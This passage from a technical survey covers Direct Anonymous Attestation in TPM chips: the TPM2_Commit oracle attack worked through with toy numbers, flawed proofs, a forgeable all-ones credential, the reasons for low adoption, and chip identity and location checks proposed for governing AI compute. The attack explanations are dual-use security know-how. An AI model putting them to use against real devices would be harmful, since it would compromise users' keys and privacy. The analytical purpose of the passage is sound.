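The weakness is in the two-command signing procedure, in which TPM2_Commit returns P^r for a point P supplied by the host and TPM2_Sign then returns s = r + c·f. An honest host uses the point B′ from its disguised credential, but the TPM did not check where P came from. A host could therefore send any point it liked and calculate

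(P^s / P^r)^(1/c) = P^f

In the toy example modulo 23, with f = 7, suppose the host sends P = 9. The TPM picks r = 3 and returns 9^3 = 16. The host sends c = 1 and gets s = 3 + 7 = 10. The host then computes 9^10 = 18 and divides by 16 to get 4, which is 9^7. Cryptographers call a TPM that can be used this way a static Diffie-Hellman oracle. It is an "oracle" because it supplies answers that the host couldn't calculate alone, and "static" because the secret exponent is always the same.

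A single answer reveals little about f, but the host can learn more by sending each answer back as the next question. Starting from 4, the host gets 8, 12, 16, 18 and 6, which are 4 raised to f, f², f³, f⁴ and f⁵. For every f from 1 to 10, f⁵ leaves a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11, so the fifth answer must be 4^1 = 4 or 4^10 = 6. It is 6, which rules out half of the possible secrets. Known algorithms do the same with much longer sequences. They work only if the sequence's length divides the number just below or just above the group's size (here, 5 divides 10 = 11 − 1), but Acar and colleagues note that there are often many suitable lengths.

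A key with 128 bits of security takes about 2^128 steps to break. Acar and colleagues calculated that about a million queries would reduce the security of a 256-bit key from 128 bits to 118. The host has to make the queries one after another, so a million would take about four days if each took a third of a second. Breaking the key would then be about a thousand times faster but still impractical.

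The oracle also worked on the TPM's ordinary elliptic-curve signing keys. Acar and colleagues reported this to the TCG, which restricted the two-command procedure to keys marked for anonymity protocols. This protected the ordinary keys, but DAA keys remained exposed because DAA requires the procedure.

### Tracing old signatures

The oracle is a more practical threat to privacy, because a single query can be enough. Camenisch and colleagues note that even an anonymous signature contains a random point and the same point raised to f. Suppose a forum has kept an anonymous signature in which the random point is 16 and the result is 18. A year later, someone seizes a laptop or infects it with malware, and sends 16 to its TPM. If the TPM returns 18, they know that this laptop made the signature.

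Malicious software running on the host can always identify the host's user. With the oracle, it can also identify signatures the user made before the infection. A scheme that prevents the identification of earlier signatures has "forward anonymity", which the TPM 2.0 commands made impossible.

### Proofs that did not hold

In 2013 Chen and Li published a proof that a host could not produce a DAA signature on a message without the TPM's cooperation. Xi and colleagues found a mistake in the proof the following year.

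Such a proof shows that anyone who could forge signatures could also compute discrete logarithms. The mathematician has to imitate a TPM for the forger without knowing f, and does this by picking c and s first and working backwards to t, as the cheat in Schnorr's protocol does. The hash function then has to return exactly this c for the message that the forger wants signed. But in TPM 2.0 a host could have the TPM hash many messages with the same t and choose among them later. With n messages, the mathematician guesses the right one only one time in n. Nobody turned this gap in the proof into a forgery, but Camenisch and colleagues thought it impossible to prove the commands secure as they stood.

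Other schemes could be broken. Lehmann gives the example of a scheme that Chen, Page and Smart designed and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted as a standard. Its credentials consist of four points, and (1, 1, 1, 1) is a valid credential for any key. Here 1 means the neutral point. Raising it to any power gives 1, so D′ = B′^f holds for every key f. Pairing it with any point also gives 1, so both of the verifier's pairing equations become 1 = 1. Anyone could therefore have passed as a genuine TPM without contacting an issuer. Verifiers can prevent this by rejecting credentials in which A′ is 1.

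Part of the trouble was that cryptographers had not agreed on how to define security for DAA. According to Lehmann, a trivially forgeable scheme could be proven secure under the definition that Brickell, Chen and Li used when they moved DAA to pairings. Another definition was so strict that no scheme could meet it. Twelve years after DAA was invented, she concluded that every earlier scheme for TPM 2.0 was either insecure or impossible to prove secure. She was presenting her own group's replacements, but anyone can check the (1, 1, 1, 1) example by hand.

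### The repair of 2017

Xi and colleagues had proposed that a TPM accept a point P only with a proof that someone outside the chip already knew P^f, so that the oracle would reveal nothing new. But the TPM would have to check these proofs and keep an authenticated list of approved points, which required a new kind of data structure. The change also ruled out EPID's signature-based revocation, in which each chip must raise points from other chips' signatures to the power of its own f.

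In the repair by Camenisch and colleagues, the host sends a string instead of a point, and the TPM hashes the string to get the point. To send P^f back as its next input, the host would have to find a string that hashes to that point, which is impractical. The TPM already treated basenames this way, so the repair extended an existing rule to the other input of TPM2_Commit.

The rest of the scheme had to change to fit. In older versions, the issuer calculated the credential's point B from A with its secret exponent y, so nobody had a string that hashed to B. The new version starts with a B made by hashing a known string, as in the FIDO Alliance's Join. Revocation lists now contain basenames instead of random bases. For the proof against forgery to work, the TPM also mixes a fresh random number into the challenge, and the host supplies half of the randomness. These changes required small edits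 to existing commands but no new ones.

In 2017 Camenisch and colleagues reported that the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) had adopted some of their changes and was reviewing the others. The TCG's *Errata for TCG Trusted Platform Module Library* (2026), which corrects the 2014 edition, contains a new signing procedure with a random number k, added "to allow a security proof". This is the simpler fix that Xi and colleagues had suggested. Because the TPM chooses k alone and k becomes part of the signature, the fix leaves open the hidden channel that Camenisch and colleagues wanted to close.

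The oracle also seems to still exist for DAA keys. According to *tpm2_commit(1)*, a manual page for the tpm2-tools command-line programs, the host can still supply a point of its choice with any key marked for anonymous signing. The Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG Trusted Platform Module Library v184* (August 2026) makes no change to TPM2_Commit or DAA signing.

Outside the TPM standard, the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO ECDAA Algorithm* (2018) is a draft based on an improved scheme with its own security proof.

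### How weak the 256-bit curve is

The TPM's 256-bit curve for DAA, BN P256, was meant to provide 128 bits of security. In a 2019 talk at the Real World Crypto conference, *Direct Anonymous Attestation in the Wild*, Casey, Chen and colleagues estimated that it provides only 85 bits and recommended a larger curve.

Camenisch et al. and Lehmann give the same figure, but they attribute the loss to the oracle, not the curve. Chen worked on both the 2017 paper and the talk, so the talk's figure probably comes from the oracle too. The figure is a worst case that no real attacker could reach. By Acar et al.'s formula, reducing security to 85 bits takes about 2^86 queries, which would take more than two quadrillion years on a TPM that answered a thousand queries a second.

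The pairing gives the curve a weakness of its own. Since pair(P^f, Q) = pair(P, Q)^f, an attacker can move the search for f from the curve to ordinary numbers of about 3,000 bits, where faster methods exist. Mathematicians improved these methods considerably in 2016, and later estimates for curves of this type and size mostly fall between 100 and 110 bits of security. This is still far beyond any attack carried out so far, but it leaves less margin for chips that stay in use for a decade. An attacker who succeeded could also compute the issuer's secret numbers x and y from its public key and give credentials to software.

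The standards already included a stronger curve, the 638-bit BN P638, but Casey and colleagues reported in 2019 that TPMs did not implement it. The TCG has since added other curves, but not for DAA. The changes recorded for 2023 in the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023) include Curve448 but no new curve for pairings. Version 185 of the TPM standard, from March 2026, adds support for Curve25519 and Curve448, neither of which is suitable for pairings.

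### A prototype for vehicles

Casey and colleagues also tested DAA's overhead on real hardware, for use in vehicles that send each other safety messages. These vehicles must be able to check that a message comes from a genuine vehicle, without letting anyone track a car by its signatures. Usually, an authority issues certificates for temporary keys. With DAA, the car can create and certify these keys itself.

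The prototype consisted of a Raspberry Pi, a TPM 2.0 developer module from Infineon and a computer made for use in vehicles. The TPM generates a temporary signing key, which the researchers call a pseudonym key, and certifies it with DAA. The car then signs its messages with this key, using an ordinary elliptic-curve signature. Casey and colleagues give these approximate times:

| Operation | Time |
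|---|---|
| Join | 820 ms, plus the issuer's work |
| Create and certify a pseudonym key | 420 ms |
| Sign a message | 80 ms |
| Verify another car's pseudonym key | 200 ms |
| Verify a message signed with that key | 10 ms |
| Revoke | 330 ms |

Join happens rarely, so its 820 milliseconds hardly matter. A car can also prepare its next pseudonym key in advance. The 200 milliseconds needed to check another car's key are harder to avoid, because a car can't check an unfamiliar key until the two cars meet. If 50 unfamiliar cars came into range together, one processor checking their keys in turn would need ten seconds. Once a key has been checked, each message signed with it takes only 10 milliseconds to check. Cars could reduce the load by changing keys less often, but others could then track them for longer. Different equipment might also help, since Catarineu and colleagues' system checked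 DAA signatures much faster.

The developers also had trouble with the chips, because the TPMs they used followed different editions of the standard with incompatible DAA signatures. Chips built to revision 1.16 with corrections up to version 1.4 signed one way, and chips with the version 1.5 corrections or revision 1.38 signed another way, so the prototype had to support both. The addition of k probably explains the incompatibility, because a verifier has to include k when it recomputes the challenge. Casey and colleagues also complained that the documentation ran to more than 1,600 pages and that few software libraries supported the unusual cryptography.

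### One stolen EK endangers every Join

Casey and colleagues examined elliptic-curve DAA with Tamarin, a program similar to ProVerif, and found an attack on Join. If an attacker has one TPM's private EK, the protocol no longer guarantees the security of Join for any TPM.

This defeats the purpose of giving each chip its own EK. If the issuer can't be sure which chip it is dealing with, it may give a credential to the wrong party.

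Casey and colleagues' fix is to include the TPM's public EK in the Join exchange, which ties the exchange to one particular chip. This adds little overhead because the public EK already exists. The attestation key's Name does a similar job in the Privacy CA's exchange.

### What a quantum computer could do

A large enough quantum computer could quickly factor large numbers and compute discrete logarithms, so it would break both the RSA and elliptic-curve forms of DAA. Nobody has built one yet, but the possibility already matters for privacy.

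Forgery is a problem only once the machine exists. Its owner could then compute an issuer's private key from the public key and produce credentials for any number of chips that don't exist. Issuers and verifiers can prevent this by moving to a new scheme before the machine is built, but chips that can't run the new scheme would need replacing.

A later fix can't protect signatures that someone has already recorded. Someone with a quantum computer could calculate f from one old signature and then pick out the chip's other recorded signatures, including those with random bases, just as if f had been published. If the issuer had kept its records from Join, they would link that f to an EK, so a person who attests anonymously today could be identified in twenty years.

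A Privacy CA is less vulnerable to this. A TPM generates its AIKs independently, so a quantum computer could not link two of them by computation alone. The attacker would also need the CA's records, or a recording of the encrypted requests in which the host sent its EK certificate and new AIK to the CA. Quantum-resistant encryption would protect future requests.

Researchers are working on quantum-resistant replacements for DAA. Casey and colleagues mention FutureTPM, a European project to develop a quantum-resistant TPM. Jeudy and Sanders' version of EPID uses lattice mathematics, for which nobody knows an efficient quantum attack.

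None of these schemes is among the algorithms the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) announced with version 185. The TCG added ML-KEM, which two parties use to establish a secret key and which can serve for the EK, and ML-DSA, an ordinary signature scheme for attestation keys. Its requirements for PCs also focus on these two algorithms, according to the TCG's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?*. The software company wolfSSL has built a software TPM to the new version, and its *Full Release Overview* lists structures only for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, along with eight new commands.

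These two algorithms are enough for a Privacy CA, but they can't replace DAA's credentials and zero-knowledge proofs, so TPM users who want DAA still need the old elliptic curves.

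## Why DAA was rarely used

Several standards include DAA, and for some years the TCG required its elliptic-curve form in TPM 2.0 chips for PCs, but there is hardly any evidence that any service relied on DAA signatures from TPMs. A feature in a standard may not be in any chip, and may go unused for years even if it is, so implementation and use each need their own evidence.

### In the standards and in the chips

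DAA has had plenty of specifications. The TCG included it in TPM 1.2 and TPM 2.0, ISO standardised several versions, and the FIDO Alliance adapted it for logging in to websites. *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, adds DAA's issuer to the general model of remote attestation. IETF drafts lapse after six months unless renewed, and the latest revision, dated 2 March 2026, had expired by 3 September while the working group was still in "last call", its final round of comments. The group could still revive the draft, but it is not currently a standard.

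By 2017 manufacturers had sold more than 500 million TPMs, but that figure may include chips built to version 1.1b, which had no DAA commands. Even a chip with the commands needs a credential from an issuer before it can make a DAA signature that verifiers will accept, and nobody seems to have published how many TPMs received such a credential.

Tests on real hardware confirm that manufacturers did build ECDAA into their chips. In *TPMScan*, Svenda, Dufka and colleagues (2024) collected data from 78 TPM versions made by six companies. In TPMs from three of the companies, they found new leaks of the random numbers used in elliptic-curve signatures, including ECDAA signatures. These numbers hide the TPM's private key, so when they leak, each signature reveals a little about the key. In the worst case they found, an attacker could calculate a private key in certain Intel TPMs from only nine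 signatures. A firmware update did not help owners whose signatures someone had already collected.

The study also suggests that the chips in use followed different revisions of the TPM 2.0 standard. Of the versions tested, 35 followed revision 1.16 and 31 followed revision 1.38. Any service that accepted DAA from ordinary PCs would therefore probably have encountered the same incompatible signatures as Casey and colleagues.

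PC manufacturers no longer have to include DAA. The TPM library defines everything a TPM can do, while a separate profile for each type of machine lists what is mandatory, according to the Trusted Computing Group's overview page *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification*. The change history in the group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025) shows that version 1.05 of the PC profile made the ECDAA algorithm, the 256-bit curve that goes with it, and the command TPM2_Commit optional, so they must have been mandatory before. Dasharo's *Compliance with specification*, a page about an open-source TPM, dates version 1.05 to 9/4/2020, presumably 4 September.

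ECDAA is still optional. The December 2025 draft of version 1.07 lists the algorithm and its curve as optional, but makes the quantum-resistant algorithms ML-KEM and ML-DSA mandatory. The Trusted Computing Group has since published version 1.07, and its *Errata for TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2026), dated 27 August, don't change ECDAA's status. A company can therefore sell a fully compliant PC TPM that can't do DAA.

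In September 2021, the TCG also made ECDAA an optional package in the requirements that laboratories use to certify a TPM's security (Trusted Computing Group, 2025). It is still optional in the version certified in 2026, according to *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM*, a page from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The PC profile's change history gives no reason for the decision. Chipmakers may simply not have wanted to keep building and testing something their customers never asked for.

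### Looking for a service that used it

In July 2016 the network engineer Radia Perlman asked a cryptography mailing list whether anything used DAA. In *Is DAA (direct anonymous attestion) being used?*, Perlman (2016) named two uses of TPMs that she knew of, neither of which used DAA. One was BitLocker, which encrypts the disk of a Windows computer. The other was software that makes the TPM act as a smart card, so that malicious programs on the PC can't see the private key.

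In a reply under the same title, Moffat (2016) mentioned OpenStack Nova, which cloud operators use to decide which server should run a virtual machine. Nova could take TPM attestation into account, but Moffat was not sure whether that meant DAA. Perlman was asking people who were likely to know whether DAA was in use, twelve years after it had entered the TPM standard. However, a mailing list is not a survey, and a company might have used DAA without telling anyone.

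Of the projects that did use DAA, Catarineu and colleagues' system did not use TPMs, and those of Akama and colleagues and Casey and colleagues were only prototypes. Developers did have some tools, since the open-source tpm2-tools include a command for the first step of a DAA signature.

The clearest evidence comes from WebAuthn, a web standard that lets people log in with a security key, a phone or a chip in their computer instead of a password. When someone registers a device with a website, the device can attest which model it is. The first edition of WebAuthn allowed devices to do this with ECDAA.

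On 28 April 2020, *Remove ECDAA?* (de Water, 2020) suggested removing the ECDAA option. De Water had found no support for it in the source code of the browsers Chromium and Firefox, or in the FIDO Alliance's metadata service, a database of login devices. The database is stronger evidence than the browser code, because a device that attested with ECDAA should have been listed there, while a browser mostly passes the attestation on to the website.

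Jones (2020) replied the next day that ECDAA was "already unusable". The working group had decided not to register an identifier for it, which websites would need to recognize the signature algorithm a device had used. Langley (2020) deleted ECDAA from the WebAuthn standard on 27 May, in *Remove mentions of ECDAA*. The whole process took 29 days. The FIDO Alliance still published another draft of the ECDAA algorithm a year later, in May 2021.

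In June 2019, Jones (2019) wrote that the working group had deliberately not registered an identifier for ECDAA "given its uncertain security state". De Water also cited an August 2018 blog post that urged developers not to implement ECDAA yet, and saw no sign that anyone had addressed its concerns. Doubts about the cryptography are therefore a documented reason that ECDAA was rarely used in WebAuthn. The lack of users probably made the problem worse, because nobody had a product that depended on fixing the flaws.

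### Few services checked strangers' computers

DAA is most useful when the verifier is a stranger, which is not the case for any of the uses in Perlman's exchange. BitLocker relies on the TPM inside the same computer, so there is no remote verifier. A smart card normally proves who its holder is, so anonymity would be pointless. A cloud operator using OpenStack checks its own servers.

Companies that manage their own computers have even less use for anonymity. A Windows server can issue certificates to a company's machines, and it may first want proof that the private key for a certificate is locked inside TPM. Microsoft's *Key Attestation* describes three ways for the server to decide whether to trust the chip:

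- It looks up a hash of the chip's EK or AIK in a list that the company's administrator maintains.
- It checks that the EK or AIK certificate comes from a CA that the administrator has approved.
- It accepts the computer's own claim that the EK belongs to a TPM.

A company can identify its own machines from the administrator's list. Microsoft's documentation doesn't show that any company considered DAA and rejected it, so that part of the explanation is a plausible inference.

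By 2026 at least one large service, the game Call of Duty, did check strangers' computers, using TPM attestation to keep out cheats. This is close to the situation DAA's designers had in mind, because players own their machines and some have a good reason to lie about what is running on them. But the game relies on AIK certificates from Microsoft, not on DAA. Players log in to an account anyway, and a game company presumably wants to recognise the computers of people it has banned. A lack of strangers to check may explain why DAA was rarely used in its first decade, but not why Call of Duty uses the older method.

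### Microsoft's certificate service and missing EK certificates

Microsoft runs the service that certifies AIKs for Windows computers, which is the job of a Privacy CA. In 2004 it was not clear who would want to run one. Microsoft had a reason to, because its customers needed attestation to work.

The old objections to a Privacy CA's records still apply. But Microsoft also makes the host software, Windows, so Windows users would have to trust the company with their privacy even under DAA. For them, DAA would mainly protect against leaks and court orders, not deliberate spying by Microsoft. This may be why so few people seem to have objected.

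The service has a more practical weakness, which is that it can't help a chip whose EK certificate is missing. On 8 June 2026 lag_of_duty (2026), in *Intel PTT EK certificate service returns 404 "Certificate not found"*, described such a case on a Microsoft support forum. The computer had an Intel Core i9-14900F processor, which contains a TPM in its firmware. The enrolment failed in two places:

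1. The computer asked Intel's online service for the EK certificate. The service returned error 404, which means that it had nothing at that address.
2. The computer asked Microsoft's service for an AIK certificate. This also returned error 404, with a message that "the authority" did not exist.

The TPM seemed to be working, and the certificates stored in the processor led back to Intel. The user cleared the TPM, reinstalled Intel's software and updated the computer's firmware, but the error remained and Call of Duty's attestation kept failing. The user blamed the attestation failure on Intel's missing certificate. This is one person's diagnosis, and one report can't tell us how common the problem is. But it does show that the owner of a genuine chip can be locked out because of a gap in someone else's records and have no way to fix it.

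DAA would not necessarily have helped. The issuer also checks the EK, so a missing EK certificate could stop the TPM from getting a DAA credential. The owner would avoid this only if the chip had already joined in the factory, which again requires manufacturers to act as issuers.

### One key for 100,000 devices

WebAuthn had several other forms of attestation, so it lost little when it dropped ECDAA. Bindel, Gama and colleagues, in *To attest or not to attest, this is the question*, compare most of them:

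| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | The device sends no attestation | The website can't check the model |
| Self | The device signs with the new login key itself | Any software could do the same |
| Basic | At least 100,000 devices share one attestation key | One stolen key affects the whole batch |
| Attestation CA | A CA certifies an AIK from the device's TPM | The CA can track the device across websites |
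| Anonymisation CA | The manufacturer's online CA issues a new certificate for each login key | Users have to trust the manufacturer |

The default is no attestation. Most websites want to know that the same person has come back, and the login key proves that without the manufacturer's help.

The basic method is a limited version of the design Camenisch rejected, in which every TPM has the same private key. The manufacturer instead puts the same key into a batch of devices, usually of one model. A website learns which batch a device belongs to but can't tell it apart from the others in that batch, of which there are at least 99,999. The device makes an ordinary signature, so it needs no code for pairings or zero-knowledge proofs. No CA has to be online when the user registers.

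Suppose a manufacturer sells 50 million devices and gives each batch of 100,000 its own key, for a total of 500 keys. If a thief extracts one key, websites can reject it and still accept 99.8 per cent of the devices, whereas rejecting a single shared key would block all 50 million. But the other 99,999 devices in the batch also stop working for any website that requires attestation, even though their owners did nothing wrong. With DAA, verifiers could reject the stolen secret and still accept every other chip.

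Bindel and colleagues consider this a serious weakness. If a batch key were stolen, every server that trusts it would have to stop trusting it, and people would have to replace their devices. They cite a published attack on a login device inside Samsung phones as a sign that such thefts can happen. Yet among the existing methods they analysed, only the basic one met their requirements for both security and unlinkability. The attestation CA met a weaker standard of unlinkability, because users have to trust the CA not to reveal which device it has certified.

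They propose a new method, based on the TokenWeaver attestation framework, that would let a batch recover after a thief compromises one device. They also write that ECDAA had seemed an interesting compromise between security, privacy and the need for an available CA. At least some researchers therefore still think the gap left by its removal is worth filling.

With an anonymisation CA, the manufacturer issues a new certificate for each login key, so websites can't match a device's registrations by comparing certificates. Bindel and colleagues found little public information about this method and assumed that it works like an attestation CA that certifies a new AIK each time. An anonymisation CA has the same basic weakness as a Privacy CA, but the manufacturer already has records of its devices, so it doesn't need another organisation to vouch for them.

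Batch keys may be good enough for logins because a false attestation usually does limited harm. Someone who registers a fake security key mostly endangers their own account, or their employer's. A key shared by 100,000 devices is much harder to accept when one false attestation could do the verifier more harm.

### Intel's billions of EPID keys

EPID seems to contradict this, since it uses the same kind of cryptography as DAA and Intel deployed it widely. Early in 2016, Intel said it had shipped more than 2.4 billion EPID keys since 2008. That September, Intel's *A Cost-Effective Foundation for End-to-End IoT Security* gave the number as more than 2.5 billion. RFID Journal's *Intel Unveils New Approach to IoT Scaling, Security* later reported over 2.7 billion, including keys in other companies' processors.

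These are counts of keys, not of people or services that used them. Intel put EPID into its chipsets from 2008 and its processors from 2011, so the total mainly reflects how many chips Intel sold. Unlike the 500 million TPMs, these chips came with credentials. Intel also had its own uses for them, including protected firmware updates, login products and copy protection for films. It later used EPID for attestation in Software Guard Extensions (SGX), its system for running programs in areas of memory that the rest of the computer can't read.

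The best explanation is probably that Intel controlled every part of the system. It designed the chips and generated the keys in its own plants and key facility. For SGX, Intel also ran the web service that checked attestations, so a company could verify one by sending it to Intel. The company didn't have to find an issuer, write code for unfamiliar mathematics or worry about incompatible chips from different manufacturers. With TPMs, the chipmaker, the issuer and the verifier could be separate organisations, and each had little reason to start before the others did.

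Control by one company also weakened the privacy that EPID was meant to provide. Intel claimed that not even the manufacturer could trace a device, but if Intel generated a chip's secret itself, that depended on Intel keeping no copy. EPID also lets a chip get its key without the issuer seeing it, which avoids this problem.

Intel shut down EPID attestation for SGX on 2 April 2025, after years of moving its newer products to ECDSA, an ordinary elliptic-curve signature scheme. In a support article last reviewed in October 2022, Intel said it had left EPID out of its latest server processors because data centre customers had moved to ECDSA, which gave them more control and made them less dependent on Intel's infrastructure. Intel's *Attestation Services* explains that ECDSA is now the only kind of attestation for SGX, and that customers can run the checking service on their own premises.

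This is Intel's account of its customers' motives, but it is easier to believe because it is unflattering to Intel. The customers objected to depending on one company, not to anonymity. Still, a data centre operator checking its own servers has nobody to hide their identities from, and there is no sign that these customers missed EPID's anonymity after giving it up for more control.

### Weighing the explanations

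The flaws in the cryptography explain what happened in WebAuthn, but they were found too late to be the main reason DAA was rarely used with TPMs. DAA had been in the TPM standard for nine years when Acar and colleagues published their attack in 2013. Researchers had found privacy problems in 2007, but nothing suggests that companies were waiting for a fix. The slow RSA calculations may have deterred some companies. Unfamiliar mathematics did not stop Intel, but it could employ a few specialists and let everyone else use the result.

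The lack of issuers is harder to judge, because companies rarely announce that they have decided not to offer a service. Running an issuer costs money, and mistakenly giving a credential to software rather than a TPM damages the issuer's reputation, while the benefits go mainly to users and verifiers. EPID supports this explanation, since it used similar mathematics and spread much further when the issuer also sold the chips. But this is only one comparison, and Intel also had products that needed attestation, while most TPM manufacturers sold a component to other companies. The effects of the lack of demand and the lack of issuers are therefore difficult to separate.

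Services used simpler methods, though whether these were good enough depends on who is judging. In nearly every case here, the verifier or the manufacturer chose the method, but anonymity mainly benefits the user. An employer, a game company or a cloud operator gains nothing from being unable to recognise a machine, and loses a convenient way to deal with abuse.

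## What identity AI chips carry and what inspectors would use it for

NVIDIA is the leading maker of chips for AI data centres. Each of its current data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI calculations) can prove which individual chip it is. The method is close to the simplest TPM design, which Camenisch rejected because every verifier sees the same permanent key.

### How an NVIDIA chip identifies itself

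In a 2023 white paper on its H100 chip, NVIDIA says it burns a private identity key into fuses on every chip at the factory, keeps the matching public key, and destroys all other copies of the private key. Each chip also carries a Per Device Identifier, a number that a verifier can use to fetch the chip's certificate from an online service that NVIDIA describes as open to the public.

The chip uses its identity key only to certify an attestation key, which it generates at each full reset. An attestation then works like this:

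1. The verifier's software generates a nonce and sends it to the GPU.
2. The GPU signs the nonce and measurements of its firmware and settings with the attestation key.
3. The software sends the signed evidence and the certificates to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.
4. The service follows the certificates from the attestation key to the identity key and on to NVIDIA's own certificate authority, and checks that NVIDIA has not revoked any of them.
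5. It compares the measurements with reference values for that GPU model and driver version.
6. It returns a signed token with the results, and the verifier decides whether to trust the GPU.

The lack of anonymity probably bothers few of NVIDIA's customers. A company that rents a GPU wants to know that its data are going into a genuine chip, and the chip belongs to the cloud provider. Identifying the chip doesn't expose a person's habits the way identifying a laptop does.

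NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier can read from the token, including the hardware model, driver and firmware versions, certificate status, and whether debugging is switched on. The list also includes a "Universal Entity Id", so even someone who sees only the token gets an identifier for the chip. Nothing in the list gives the chip's location, its owner or the AI model it is running. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the newer Blackwell generation uses the same process and list for single GPUs.

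NVIDIA also uses TPMs, in the trays that hold the switches between its GPUs. It certifies each TPM's attestation key in advance, without a Privacy CA, in a format defined by the Trusted Computing Group (TCG). Separate security chips protect some of its other components. For those chips, NVIDIA does not support attestation certificates from anyone else (NVIDIA, 2026), so an international body could not simply replace NVIDIA's certificates with its own.

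None of these documents describes an anonymous or pseudonymous mode. The white paper uses the word "anonymous" only for the basic health report that remote technicians can still read when a GPU is in its protected mode. Other makers of AI chips, such as AMD and Google, may do things differently.

### Registries, inspections and location checks

Proposals for controlling AI chips internationally often start by giving each chip an identity. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlines a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In its first phase, the most advanced chips would get unique IDs and entries in a registry. The next phase would add random audits and a chain of custody, meaning a record of who has held each chip, and only later would special security features be added inside the chips. Countries that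 did not accept international safeguards could not import the chips. Belfield also expects inspectors to visit data centres, look for signs of tampering and compare what they find with the operators' usage reports.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance. The simplest method it describes is for inspectors to visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This could start immediately, because it needs no new hardware. Inspectors might have to visit fairly small sites too, since several groups of about 5,000 chips could work together on one large training run.

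Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Only a few companies make the chips, so inspectors could start counting at the factory. But if someone diverts chips before the first count, inspectors who check only declared data centres will never see them.

Chips could also prove their location remotely. In a method that Brass and Aarne described in 2024, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, and the signal has to go there and back, so

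greatest possible distance = ½ × response time × 200,000 km/s

An answer that takes one millisecond must come from within 100 kilometres. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area further.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, checked the locations of rented GPUs using a public network of measuring stations. They placed an NVIDIA B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tested. They excluded one of the 169 stations that responded because it gave a physically impossible result, apparently because its registered position was wrong. They could place an older V100 only within 270 kilometres of its declared site, as no station was as close to it.

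Alpay and Alpay also point out that a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because an operator can delay an answer but can't make the signal travel faster. Inspectors can therefore use delays to confirm that a chip is in an approved country, but not to show that it is in a forbidden one.

The answer also has to come from the right chip. If someone extracts a chip's private key, a computer at the approved site can answer the challenges while the chip works elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem for remote location checks. NVIDIA does not claim to prevent it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats the company's protections do not cover.

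### Recognising a chip by its physical differences

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes a way to identify chips without relying on a key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model, and software can measure some of them. The paper's program makes the small processors inside a GPU (an H200 has 132) race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs from one GPU to another, and the program records that order over many rounds as a fingerprint.

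If a chip always gave the same fingerprint, its owner could record the fingerprint and move the chip away. Tee and Happel's program therefore takes a random number, called a seed, that determines which parts of each processor participate and how long they wait. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many seeds. An inspector would later send one of those seeds that nobody had used since and compare the result with the record.

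Tee and Happel tested 24 rented H200s, with two seeds and ten runs for each seed. They stored eight of every ten runs and tried to match the other two against them. They identified the right chip from a single run 98.8 per cent of the time, and every time when they took the better match from two runs.

Tee and Happel call this a proof of concept. With so few chips tested, the error rate could still be 1.5 per cent despite the perfect score, or 15,000 mistakes in a million chips. A larger registry would probably also contain more chips with similar fingerprints. They have yet to show that a fingerprint stays the same after months of use, a move to another site or a change in temperature. Someone might also learn to simulate a chip well enough to produce its fingerprint without having the chip.

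Timing is another difficulty. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the inspector has to subtract from the response time to work out the distance. If an operator ran the program 1 per cent faster, the 29 milliseconds gained would be enough to hide a move of 2,900 kilometres. Tee and Happel warn that operators could cheat in this way, for instance by running the chip above its normal speed.

Alpay and Alpay also combine a fingerprint with a location check and claim that this stops another computer from answering on the chip's behalf. That claim seems too strong, because they time a network connection to the host but measure the GPU's fingerprint separately. A computer at the approved site could answer the timed messages and fetch the fingerprint from a chip somewhere else. Tee and Happel avoid this by timing the fingerprint itself.

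Other work suggests that fingerprinting does not depend on a single method. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compares two GPUs of the same model by how long each of their processors takes to read from memory. The averages were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern across the processors differed enough to tell the two chips apart every time. Alpay and Alpay found that such a pattern stayed stable during six hours of heavy use. They compared two different models, though, so their result doesn't show that the method can distinguish chips of the same model.

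Fingerprints could also reveal that anonymous signatures came from the same chip. Alpay and Alpay's program runs as ordinary code on the GPU, without special privileges. An inspector allowed to run it could recognise a chip on a later visit even if the chip signed everything with DAA. The fingerprint would then work as a pseudonym, and a registry linking fingerprints to known chips would let the inspector identify the chip. An operator that wanted its chips to stay anonymous would therefore have to control what code inspectors could run.

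Some fingerprints reveal less about a chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small rounding differences in a GPU's arithmetic, which are the same for every GPU of a given model. From these, an inspector can tell which GPU model did a calculation but not which chip. The operator can therefore hand the work to another GPU of the same model without the inspector noticing.

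### The US Chip Security Act

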